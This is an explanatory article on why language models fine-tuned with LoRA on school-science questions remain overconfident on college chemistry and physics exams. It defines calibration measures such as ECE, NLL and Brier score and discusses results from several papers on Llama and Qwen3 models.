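# Overconfidence of fine-tuned language models on unfamiliar science questions, and how far uncertainty methods reduce it

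## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to be overconfident on science questions?

A language model is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher than the rate at which those answers are right. This often happens after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general-purpose model to one task, especially when the training set is small. Much of the research on overconfidence uses multiple-choice science questions, because each has one correct option and researchers can read off the model's probability for every option. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on elementary-school science and then test it on harder material, up to college chemistry and physics. The model's accuracy drops a lot on the harder questions, but the probabilities it assigns to its answers drop much less.

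Suppose a model fine-tuned on school science is given an introductory physics question. A satellite moves from one circular orbit around the Earth to another with four times the radius. Does its speed (A) fall to a quarter, (B) fall to a half, (C) stay the same or (D) double? The answer is B, because orbital speed varies with the inverse square root of the radius, but the model picks A and gives it a probability of 94%.

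The question and the model's answer are invented, but the percentage is realistic. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on about 5,000 school-science questions. On new questions from the same source it was right 94.6% of the time, so probabilities around 94% would have been about what it deserved. On college physics it was right 66.5% of the time, and its average probability for the option it picked may still have been as high as 94%. (That figure is an upper limit, which follows from the error measure defined below.)

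### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To make it answer a multiple-choice question, researchers write a prompt that contains the question and its lettered options and stops where the answer should come. The prompt for four-option questions in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) ends with "Answer:". The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers keep only the logits for A, B, C and D.

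A standard function, the softmax, then turns the four scores $z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

Suppose the four options in the satellite question get scores of 6, 3, 1 and 1. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 94.1% for A, 4.7% for B, and 0.6% each for C and D. The model picks the option with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

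The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, while doubling all four raises the probability of A to 99.7%. The model picks the same answer in both cases. Its confidence can therefore be far too high or too low without affecting its accuracy, and some remedies for overconfidence rely on this.

Confidence here means the probability from the softmax. Other researchers ask a chat model to state its confidence as a percentage, which may differ from the softmax probability. Samplawski and colleagues prompt the model for only the letter of its chosen option, so it writes out no reasoning before it answers.

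### How LoRA changes the model

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the usual training algorithm keeps two running averages for each weight it adjusts. This triples the memory that the model would need by itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this extra memory by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

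A layer of the network normally multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. With LoRA the output becomes

$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, together called the adapter. If $W_0$ has $n_{out}$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $n_{out}$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and most of this research sets it to 8. The adapter then has $r(n_{in} + n_{out})$ trainable numbers.

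Meta's Llama 2 7B, the model used in the first experiments of this kind, has attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights each. Attention lets the model draw on earlier words in the text. A rank-8 adapter for one of these matrices has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. Yang and colleagues attached adapters to the "query" and "value" matrices in each of the model's 32 attention layers, and to the output layer that produces the scores. The same formula gives a total of about 4.5 million trainable numbers, though Yang and colleagues report roughly 6 million. Both counts are less than a thousandth of the model's 7 billion weights.

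At the start of training, $B$ is all zeros, which leaves the pretrained model's abilities fully intact (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *BLoB*). Each training step uses four questions and adjusts $A$ and $B$ to make the correct letters a little more probable. Yang and colleagues took their main measurements after 5,000 steps, when the model had gone through the school-science questions about four times. A 10,000-step run on these questions took them about two and a half hours and 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

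This procedure, with no uncertainty method added, is plain fine-tuning. Tables in the papers usually label it "MLE", for maximum likelihood estimation.

### Measuring the mismatch

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so one wrong answer given with 94% confidence doesn't show that a model is overconfident, because a calibrated model gets six in a hundred such answers wrong. If only 65 of a hundred such answers are correct, the model is overconfident.

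The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_k|$ is the number in bin $k$, $\text{acc}(B_k)$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_k)$ is their average confidence. Samplawski and colleagues follow earlier work in using $K = 15$ bins. The bins are usually equally wide and run from 0 to 100%. With four options, the picked answer has a probability of at least 25%, so the three lowest bins stay empty.

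A toy set of ten answers shows the calculation. To keep it short, the answers fall into only three of the fifteen bins.

| Answers in bin | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 3 | 60% | 36 points | 0.5 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 70% | 2 | 66.7% | 3.3 points | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 50% | 10 points | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The ECE is 18 + 1 + 2 = 21%. Average confidence over all ten answers is 77% and accuracy is 60%, a difference of only 17 points. The two numbers disagree because the last bin is underconfident. In the plain averages its error cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere, whereas ECE takes each gap as a positive number. (With so few answers luck matters a great deal: one more correct guess in the last bin would have raised the ECE to 31%.)

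ECE is therefore never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which gives the upper limit for Qwen3-14B. Its ECE on college physics was 27.4% and its accuracy was 66.5%, so its average confidence was at most 93.9%. It was exactly 93.9% if the model was not underconfident in any bin.

Yang and colleagues point out that a model answering at random can have a perfect ECE of zero. If it gives each of four options 25% and is right a quarter of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy, but its probabilities don't help identify the right answer. Papers therefore report at least one other measure that also improves when the model answers correctly.

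The usual one is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It looks only at the probability that the model gave to the correct option:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n(\text{correct option})$$

NLL uses the natural logarithm, and lower is better. In the satellite example, the correct option, B, received a probability of 4.7%, which gives an NLL of 3.06. If B had been the option with 94.1%, the NLL would have been 0.06. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 1.39 on every question, so any model with a higher average would have done better by giving every option 25%, whatever its accuracy. NLL has no upper limit. A probability of 0.1% on the correct option gives an NLL of 6.9, about five times the score for an even spread, so a few extremely confident mistakes can dominate the average for a whole test.

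The Brier score is less sensitive to such extremes. For each question it takes the difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the squares over the options:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} (p_{n,i} - y_{n,i})^2$$

with $y_{n,i}$ standing for the truth. The satellite answer scores about 0.88 for the probability misplaced on A and 0.91 for the probability missing from B, 1.79 in total. The worst possible score is 2, and an even spread over four options scores 0.75.

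A model can improve its NLL or Brier score either by getting more answers right or by attaching better probabilities to the same answers. Two models with equal accuracy can be compared directly on these scores, but a better NLL from a more accurate model is only weak evidence of better calibration.

### From school science to college exams

The training questions nearly always come from OpenBookQA (OBQA), a dataset modelled on open-book exams that Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018). The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. Crowd workers each received one fact at random, thought of a second, everyday fact to combine with it, and wrote a question with four options. For example, one question is whether a pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat would let the most heat through. Answering it requires the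 fact from the book that metal conducts heat and the everyday fact that steel is a metal.

Mihaylov and colleagues kept a question only if two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word associations, both failed on it, and at least four out of five other workers then answered it correctly. They kept 5,957 of 8,140 questions and put 4,957 in the training set and 500 each in the validation and test sets. They estimated human accuracy at close to 92%, while the science question-answering systems of the time did little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. The questions are no longer hard for a model like Qwen3-14B, which scores 94.6%, above the human estimate, even though the prompts in the calibration experiments contain only the question and its options, not the book.

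After fine-tuning on OBQA, researchers test the same model, with no further training, at increasing distances from what it was trained on.

| Test set | Distance from the training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA | In-distribution | 500 |
| ARC-Easy | Small shift | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | Small shift | 1,172 |
| MMLU college chemistry | Large shift | About 100 |
| MMLU college physics | Large shift | About 100 |

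ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is a set of science questions with an easier and a harder part, published by Peter Clark and colleagues in 2018. One question asks which landform results from the constructive force of a glacier. The correct answer is the pile of rocks that a melting glacier leaves behind, and the three wrong options describe ice carving, scratching or roughening the land. The questions are close to OBQA's in style and level. The numbers in the table are for the official test sets, but Yang and colleagues used the smaller validation sets, which have 570 easy and 299 harder questions.

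MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from law to virology, that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. The satellite question shows roughly what college physics questions require, which is a short calculation using a law that the question does not mention. An equivalent chemistry question, also invented, is "How many unpaired electrons does an isolated Fe³⁺ ion have in its ground state?", with the options 0, 1, 3 and 5. The answer is 5, one in each 3d orbital. Everyday knowledge of the kind in the steel-spoon example does not help with either question.

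OBQA's questions are all about science, although papers in this field usually file it under "common-sense reasoning". Yang and colleagues list it among six such tasks, alongside ARC, two versions of a set of pronoun puzzles called Winogrande, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Wang and colleagues use the same grouping but also describe OBQA as elementary-level science. The label has some basis, since every question was meant to need an everyday fact as well as a scientific one. When Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 training questions, they found that 21% didn't need the science fact, including one about what clouds are like on a rainy day. Moving from OBQA to college physics therefore keeps the format and broad field the same, and mainly changes how much the model has to know.

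### Where the test came from

Yang and colleagues devised the test in 2023 to evaluate Laplace-LoRA, their method for adding uncertainty estimates to an adapter after training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OBQA and used the two parts of ARC as the smaller shift. For the larger shift, they used four subject areas from MMLU, none of them chemistry or physics: four exams in computer science, one in electrical engineering, three in law and seven in health, ranging from nutrition to professional medicine.

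In 2024, Wang and colleagues kept the first half of this design to test BLoB, a method that learns uncertainty during fine-tuning, but replaced the four subject areas with college chemistry and college physics. The test became more coherent because it covered only science, but much smaller, with two exams instead of fifteen. The two papers' results for the "larger shift" therefore come from different exams and can't be compared directly.

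Samplawski and colleagues say that essentially all work on Bayesian adapters since Laplace-LoRA has used its evaluation scheme. They think fine-tuning on OBQA and testing on ARC or MMLU is a poor test of how a model handles unfamiliar data, because the result depends so heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They still ran a version of this test on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, adding biology, computer science and mathematics to the two college subjects. They took the questions from MMLU-Redux 2.0, which corrects a number of known errors in MMLU.

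## How much does calibration error grow from school science to college chemistry and physics?

After plain fine-tuning on OBQA, a model's ECE is roughly two to six times as large on college physics as on new OBQA questions. It ranges from about 5% to 21% on OBQA, depending on the model, and from about 26% to 38% on college physics. ECE is usually somewhat lower on college chemistry than on physics, at 18% to 32%.

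### Two generations of Llama

The oldest model with results on these exams is Llama 2 7B, from 2023. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it and Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released a year later, on OBQA as baselines for a new uncertainty method. The figures below are averages over three training runs, with accuracy and ECE in percent.

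| Test set | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 7B NLL | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B NLL | Llama 3.1 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 81.5 | 0.73 | 87.9 | 0.61 | 9.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 0.92 | 86.8 | 0.72 | 10.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.2 | 1.16 | 81.5 | 1.07 | 14.5 |
| College chemistry | 40.6 | 1.56 | 45.8 | 1.91 | 32.5 |
| College physics | 28.8 | 1.66 | 42.4 | 2.25 | 38.4 |

Llama 2 answered four in five OBQA questions correctly but fewer than three in ten physics questions, where guessing would get 25%. A calibrated model with that physics accuracy would have an average confidence of about 29%, but Llama 2's was probably much higher. Shi and colleagues also trained a version with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. Its physics accuracy was almost the same, at 28.5%, and its ECE was 17.6% in chemistry and 30.3% in physics.

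For Llama 3.1, ECE rose only slightly from OBQA to the two parts of ARC, by one point on ARC-Easy and just under five on ARC-Challenge. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model directly on ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy on that test was 81.1% and its ECE 16.4%, no better than the model trained on OBQA. Direct training did help on ARC-Easy, where it raised accuracy to 91.7% and lowered ECE to 7.0%. ECE rose much more on the college exams. Between ARC-Challenge and chemistry, it more than doubled, and accuracy fell by 36 points.

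NLL shows how costly the confident mistakes were. In both college subjects, both models did worse than the 1.39 of an even spread. Llama 3.1 got more questions right than Llama 2 in chemistry and in physics, yet its NLL was worse in both. It must have given the correct option much lower probabilities when it was wrong. (Its training was also slightly longer, with five passes through the questions instead of about four, which may explain part of the difference.)

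### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The two Llama models differ in much more than their number of parameters, so comparing them can't show the effect of size. Samplawski and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained all five of their Qwen3 models with the same recipe. Each figure is a percentage averaged over four training runs.

| Parameters | OBQA accuracy | OBQA ECE | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry ECE | Physics accuracy | Physics ECE |
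|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 69.5 | 20.9 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 81.9 | 10.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 | 45.3 | 25.6 |
| 4 billion | 91.2 | 7.3 | 66.3 | 24.1 | 59.7 | 28.5 |
| 8 billion | 92.4 | 5.6 | 71.3 | 18.2 | 57.3 | 31.0 |
| 14 billion | 94.6 | 4.6 | 68.7 | 24.4 | 66.5 | 27.4 |

On OBQA, calibration improves with every increase in model size. In physics, all of the improvement comes between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The 14-billion model has a slightly higher ECE than the 1.7-billion model, though its accuracy is 21 points higher. Chemistry shows no steady trend. Each exam has about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

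As a result, the ratio of physics error to OBQA error rises with model size, from 1.8 in the smallest model through 2.4, 3.9 and 5.5 to 6.0 in the largest. The largest model's error is less than a quarter of the smallest model's on OBQA but only 28% lower in physics, so testing only on OBQA would overstate how much calibration in physics improves with size.

In physics, models of every size have a worse NLL than they would get by spreading probability evenly across the answers, ranging from 1.56 for the largest model to 1.98 for the smallest. In chemistry, the 14-billion-parameter model has a worse NLL than the 1.7-billion-parameter model (1.48 compared with 1.14), although it is 16 points more accurate.

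The Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one mistake, is more favourable. In physics, the three larger models score between 0.56 and 0.69, better than the 0.75 from giving every option equal probability, so their probabilities carry some useful information. The poor NLL comes largely from mistakes in which the correct option received almost no probability.

### How much of the growth comes from accuracy, and how much from confidence

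Neither paper reports average confidence, but the sum of accuracy and ECE again gives an upper limit. For Qwen3-14B, that limit is 93.9% in physics and 99.2% (94.6 + 4.6) on OBQA. If its average confidence was close to the limit on both tests, accuracy fell by 28 points from OBQA to physics, while confidence fell by about 5. The 23-point difference is the growth in ECE. If confidence had fallen as much as accuracy, the ECE would have stayed at 4.6%.

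The same calculation for the other models gives a less uniform picture. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence ceiling, OBQA | Confidence ceiling, physics | Fall in ceiling | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.4% | 65.1% | 25.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.4% | 70.9% | 21.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.5% | 88.2% | 10.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.0% | 88.3% | 9.7 | 35.1 |
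| Qwen3-14B | 99.2% | 93.9% | 5.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 | 45.5 |

The error grew because the ceiling fell less than accuracy did in every model. But only the larger Qwen3 models stayed nearly as confident as their accuracy fell. For every ten points of accuracy lost, the ceiling fell by about two points in Qwen3-14B and six in Qwen3-0.6B. Although the smallest model's confidence fell substantially in physics, it still had the highest ECE of the Qwen3 models there, because its calibration error was already 21 points on OBQA and its accuracy in physics dropped almost to the level of guessing.

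The table also shows that physics calibration stops improving with model size because confidence grows at least as fast as accuracy. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy in physics rose by 21 points and the ceiling on confidence rose by 23.

These figures are upper limits on average confidence, so Qwen3-14B's confidence may have fallen by more than 5 points. In a test of 100 questions, chance alone will make the model look underconfident in a few bins, which raises the ECE and pushes the upper limit above the true average.

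The NLL offers a rough check on this. If the model's correct answers added nothing to its NLL of 1.56 in physics, the wrong answers, a third of the total, would have to average 4.6 each, which corresponds to a probability of about 1% on the correct option. On OBQA, where the NLL was 0.28 and 5.4% of the answers were wrong, the same calculation gives 5.2 per wrong answer, or a probability of about 0.6%. Both probabilities are slightly too low because correct answers add a little to the NLL, but they suggest that the model's mistakes in physics were nearly as extreme as those on OBQA and about six times as frequent.

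An ECE for an unfamiliar subject means little without the accuracy, because two models can have similar ECEs but very different accuracy and confidence. In physics, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 31.0% and an NLL of 1.69, while Llama 2 trained with weight decay had an ECE of 30.3% and an NLL of 1.65. But Qwen3-8B was right 57% of the time and its confidence may have been as high as 88%, while Llama 2 was right 28% of the time and its average confidence was at most 59%.

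### Other subjects

Calibration error may depend on how unfamiliar an exam is and on how well the model answers questions in its subject. The results for biology, computer science and mathematics help to separate these two influences, because none of the five exams is in the fine-tuning data, but Qwen3-14B is much better at some than at others.

| Subject | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
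| Biology | 87.8% | 10.4% | 98.2% |
| Computer science | 74.0% | 18.3% | 92.3% |
| Chemistry | 68.7% | 24.4% | 93.1% |
| Mathematics | 68.2% | 23.4% | 91.6% |
| Physics | 66.5% | 27.4% | 93.9% |

Accuracy varies by 21 points across the five subjects, while the confidence ceiling varies by fewer than 7. Subjects with lower accuracy therefore have higher ECE. The only exception is the order of chemistry and mathematics, whose accuracies differ by half a point.

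Increasing model size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy in biology from 56.4% to 84.2% and cut the ECE from 28.0% to 12.2%. In physics, accuracy rose only half as much, from 45.3% to 59.7%, and the ECE went up by three points. The larger model's confidence ceiling was much closer to 100% in both subjects, but only in biology was its accuracy high enough to justify most of that confidence.

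## Why does confidence stay high when accuracy falls?

Accuracy on an unfamiliar exam depends mostly on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Confidence depends on the gaps between the model's scores for the four answer letters, and fine-tuning on OBQA tends to widen those gaps. The training questions don't include harder subjects, so nothing in the training rewards narrower gaps on them. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, which can all be true at once. Some of the overconfidence may also predate fine-tuning.

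### Larger scores keep lowering the training loss

Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the NLL on the training questions. For one question, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of option $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Each training step adjusts the weights so that the scores move against these derivatives: the correct option's score goes up and the others go down. The derivatives would be zero only if the correct option had a probability of exactly 100%, which a softmax never produces. The pressure weakens as confidence grows, but it doesn't stop once the answer is right.

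Suppose a training question gets scores of 6, 3, 1 and 1, as in the satellite example, but the first option is correct. The model already picks it with 94.1% confidence. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores are −0.059, 0.047, 0.006 and 0.006, so the next training step still widens the gaps between the first score and the others.

The simplest way to widen every gap is to multiply all the scores by a common factor $s$. Starting from $s = 1$, the loss then changes at the rate

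$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_c$$

where $c$ is the correct option. The sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it is smaller than the highest score. If the correct option has the highest score, the rate is negative, and a larger factor lowers the loss without changing the answer. If a wrong option has the highest score, a large enough factor always raises the loss.

The table below shows the average loss on a toy set in which every question has the same four scores. On questions the model gets wrong, the correct option has a score of 3.

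| Scores multiplied by | Confidence | Loss if all answers are right | Loss if 5% are wrong | Loss if a third are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 94.1% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 0.000006 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

If all the answers are right, a larger factor is always better, so there is no best one. With 5% wrong, the best of the four factors is 1, and with a third wrong it is 0.5. A model that makes few mistakes in training therefore ends up with scores that suit a test with few mistakes. Those scores are too confident for college physics, where Qwen3-14B gets a third of the questions wrong.

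This explanation is older than research on fine-tuned language models. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Ziming Wang et al., 2025) credits it to earlier studies of simpler networks trained from scratch. The calculation shows only what the loss rewards. How much the scores grow depends on the training data and the length of training.

### Small training sets and repeated questions

With a small training set, a model goes through the same questions many times and can learn to answer nearly all of them. After that, it makes almost no mistakes that would hold the scores down. Samplawski and colleagues provide evidence from Winogrande, the set of two-option pronoun puzzles, which comes in several sizes. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on four of the sizes, always with 5,000 steps of four questions each, and used the same test set for all of them. A model therefore went through the smallest training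 set 125 times but the largest only about twice. Accuracy and ECE are in percent.

| Training questions | Passes | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE | 0.6B accuracy | 0.6B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 71.7 | 26.4 | 55.5 | 40.7 |
| 640 | 31 | 76.0 | 22.7 | 57.4 | 40.1 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 81.3 | 17.0 | 57.6 | 16.4 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 85.9 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 8.8 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. Its confidence ceiling (accuracy plus ECE) stayed at about 98% for the three smaller sets and fell to 91% only with the largest. The smallest model's accuracy hardly changed while its ceiling fell from 96% to 68%, so nearly all of its improvement came from lower confidence. Most of that drop came between 640 and 2,558 questions, although the ECE with 2,558 questions varied a lot between training runs.

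These results fit the explanation well, but they don't separate the effect of the number of different questions from the effect of the number of repetitions. A run of 5,000 steps on OBQA's 4,957 questions makes about four passes, which puts it between the last two rows of the table. OBQA may still produce more overconfidence than its size suggests, because it is easy for strong models. Qwen3-14B gets nearly all new OBQA questions right, so it would make few mistakes in training even if it trained on each question only once.

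### Training on what the model already knows

Ziming Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters if a model already knows the answers to its training questions. They first sorted the OBQA questions by whether Llama 3 8B could answer them before fine-tuning. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected repeated answers. A question counted as "known" if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and as "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, even when the researchers sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities. They left out the questions in between.

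They then built six training sets of equal size. One had only unknown questions, one had only known questions, and the other four mixed unknown and known questions in ratios of 4:1, 3:2, 2:3 and 1:4. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and tested all six copies on OBQA, ARC-Challenge and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. ECE tended to rise with the share of known questions on all three tests, while accuracy showed no regular pattern. Even the 4:1 mixture, with only one known question in five, led to worse calibration than unknown questions alone.

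Measurements during training show how this happened. With known questions, accuracy on the OBQA test stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence continued to climb. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The two kinds of training also differed in how confident the models were when they were wrong. After training on known questions, average confidence was above 85% for right and wrong answers alike. After training on unknown questions, the model was clearly less confident in its wrong answers. The AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.85 for this model after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known questions. (A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.)

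The effect of known questions on ECE also appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It appeared in training on MathQA and on open-ended medical questions, and in training that updated all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or dataset.

The meaning of "unknown" is less clear here. A model that guessed among four options would sometimes be right over so many attempts, so the unknown questions must be mostly ones where the model consistently chose a wrong option. Training on them therefore targets the model's consistent mistakes, which the cross-entropy loss penalises most when scores are large. On known questions, the model already gives the right answer, so the loss can fall only if its confidence rises. The result may thus come from the same mechanism as in the toy table, with the choice of questions determining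 the share of mistakes.

Ziming Wang and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by removing some of the known questions from ordinary training sets, with mixed results. Removing 25% of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OBQA, although accuracy rose on both. They suggest that the best proportion differs between datasets. Their training method, CogCalib, keeps the known questions but limits how much the model's confidence on them grows.

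### One adapter out of many

An adapter has far more trainable parameters than OBQA has training questions, so many different adapters would fit those questions about equally well. These adapters could give different answers in physics, where the training data provide little evidence about which answer is right. Plain fine-tuning produces only one of them, and its confidence doesn't account for the answers the others might give.

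Suppose that two adapters fit OBQA equally well. On the satellite question, one gives A 94.1% and B 4.7%, and the other gives B 94.1% and A 4.7%. Averaging them gives both options 49.4%, which reflects how little the training data settle the matter. Either adapter alone would report 94.1%. Bayesian methods extend this average to a whole posterior $P(\Delta \mid \mathcal{D})$, the distribution over adapters $\Delta$ given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

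$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int P(y \mid x, \Delta)\, P(\Delta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\Delta$$

If this is why confidence stays high, methods that take account of other adapters should become much less certain on unfamiliar input, while a single adapter should not. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, accuracy dropped sharply, but the plainly fine-tuned model still put most of its probability on one answer (low entropy) for the questions it got wrong. Four Bayesian methods were much less certain when they were wrong at that noise level.

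However, temperature scaling did about as well as the Bayesian methods, even though it uses the same single adapter and only shrinks its scores. Much of the plain model's certainty on noisy images must therefore have come from scores that were too large, which is a simpler fault than ignoring other possible adapters.

A more direct test is to train several adapters and average their probabilities. Samplawski and colleagues did this with ten adapters for each Qwen3 model, each trained from a different random seed. In college physics, averaging lowered ECE by only one to three percentage points in the four smaller models and by nine in the largest. Ten training runs on the same data may produce rather similar adapters, so this test could understate how much the possible adapters disagree. Still, relying on a single adapter seems to explain only part of the calibration error in the smaller models.

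### Does the answer format carry confidence over to new subjects?

None of these explanations fully accounts for why confidence stays high when the questions move from school science to college physics, because large scores on OBQA questions need not carry over to physics questions. One possible reason they do carry over is that OBQA and MMLU share a lettered format. Fine-tuning may teach the model to produce widely separated scores whenever it sees this format, whatever the subject. Accuracy would still fall in physics, because the model learns little physics from a few thousand school-science questions.

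A good test of this hypothesis would be to fine-tune one model on OBQA with lettered options and another on the same questions with free-text answers, then compare their confidence on physics questions. Ziming Wang and colleagues provide a rougher comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on OBQA and two open-ended datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and a version of the medical exam set MedMCQA without lettered options. They then tested all three models on ARC-Challenge. The ceiling is again accuracy plus ECE, and all results are in percent.

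| Fine-tuned on | Answers in training | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | Letters | 79.1 | 18.0 | 97.1 |
| HotpotQA | Free text | 64.8 | 15.9 | 80.7 |
| MedMCQA | Free text | 73.6 | 6.9 | 80.4 |

The ceiling is about 16 points higher after training on lettered questions. That model's accuracy is less than six points higher than the MedMCQA model's, so better answers justify only part of the extra confidence. The format hypothesis predicts this. But OBQA also shares its subject with ARC-Challenge, and the two open-ended training sets are two to four times as large, so the difference may have other causes.

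The format can't be the whole explanation either, because two models with no fine-tuning on lettered answers were poorly calibrated in physics. On MMLU physics questions (a wider set than the college exam), the HotpotQA model had an accuracy of 55.8% and an ECE of 22.9%, and the MedMCQA model had an accuracy of 51.7% and an ECE of 18.1%.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) offers indirect support from translation, question answering and mathematics. It found that after fine-tuning, a model's confidence depends partly on how similar an output is to the training data, regardless of the output's quality. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answers new ones with a single letter, which is about as similar to its training data as an output can be.

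### How much is fine-tuning itself to blame?

Samplawski and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning on six tasks. Two of the tasks are familiar and a third is SLAKE. MathVerse consists of mathematics problems with diagrams. In Circuit Logic, the model must give the output of a logical circuit, and in SymbolicRegressionQA it must identify the formula that matches a plotted curve. The last column gives the NLL of a model that assigns equal probability to every option.

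| Task | Training questions | Accuracy before → after | NLL before → after | NLL of even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2% → 51.3% | 1.75 → 4.76 | 1.39 |
| Winogrande (small) | 640 | 51.1% → 76.0% | 1.66 → 2.61 | 0.69 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9% → 89.2% | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2% → 91.8% | 0.95 → 0.83 | 1.39 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 38.7% → 84.2% | 2.01 → 0.29 | 0.69 |
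| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3% → 96.6% | 1.92 → 0.09 | 1.39 |

The case against fine-tuning is clearest on MathVerse, where training barely helped the model answer new questions and nearly tripled its NLL. If correct answers added nothing to the NLL, each wrong answer would have contributed an average of 3.5 before fine-tuning and 9.8 afterwards. On the questions it got wrong, the model would then have typically given the correct option a probability of about 3% before fine-tuning and 0.006% afterwards. On Winogrande and SLAKE, NLL also got worse, even though the model became much more accurate.

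The two tasks with 10,000 training questions improved greatly on both measures, which again suggests that small training sets are part of the problem. ARC-Challenge doesn't fit this pattern, because its NLL improved slightly with only 1,119 questions. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from better probabilities.

The untuned model was evidently already far too sure of some wrong answers before fine-tuning. On five of the six tasks, its NLL was worse than if it had given every option equal probability. On Winogrande it was right about as often as a coin toss, yet its NLL was more than twice what it would have got by giving both options 50%. It was also overconfident on ARC-Challenge, despite being right 91.2% of the time. Its NLL there was 0.95, but it would have been about 0.39 if the model had always given its chosen option 91.2% and split the rest evenly. Some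 of this may come from problems with the answer format, such as a preference for one letter or word. The model's 38.7% accuracy on Circuit Logic, where guessing gets about 50%, is a possible sign of such a problem.

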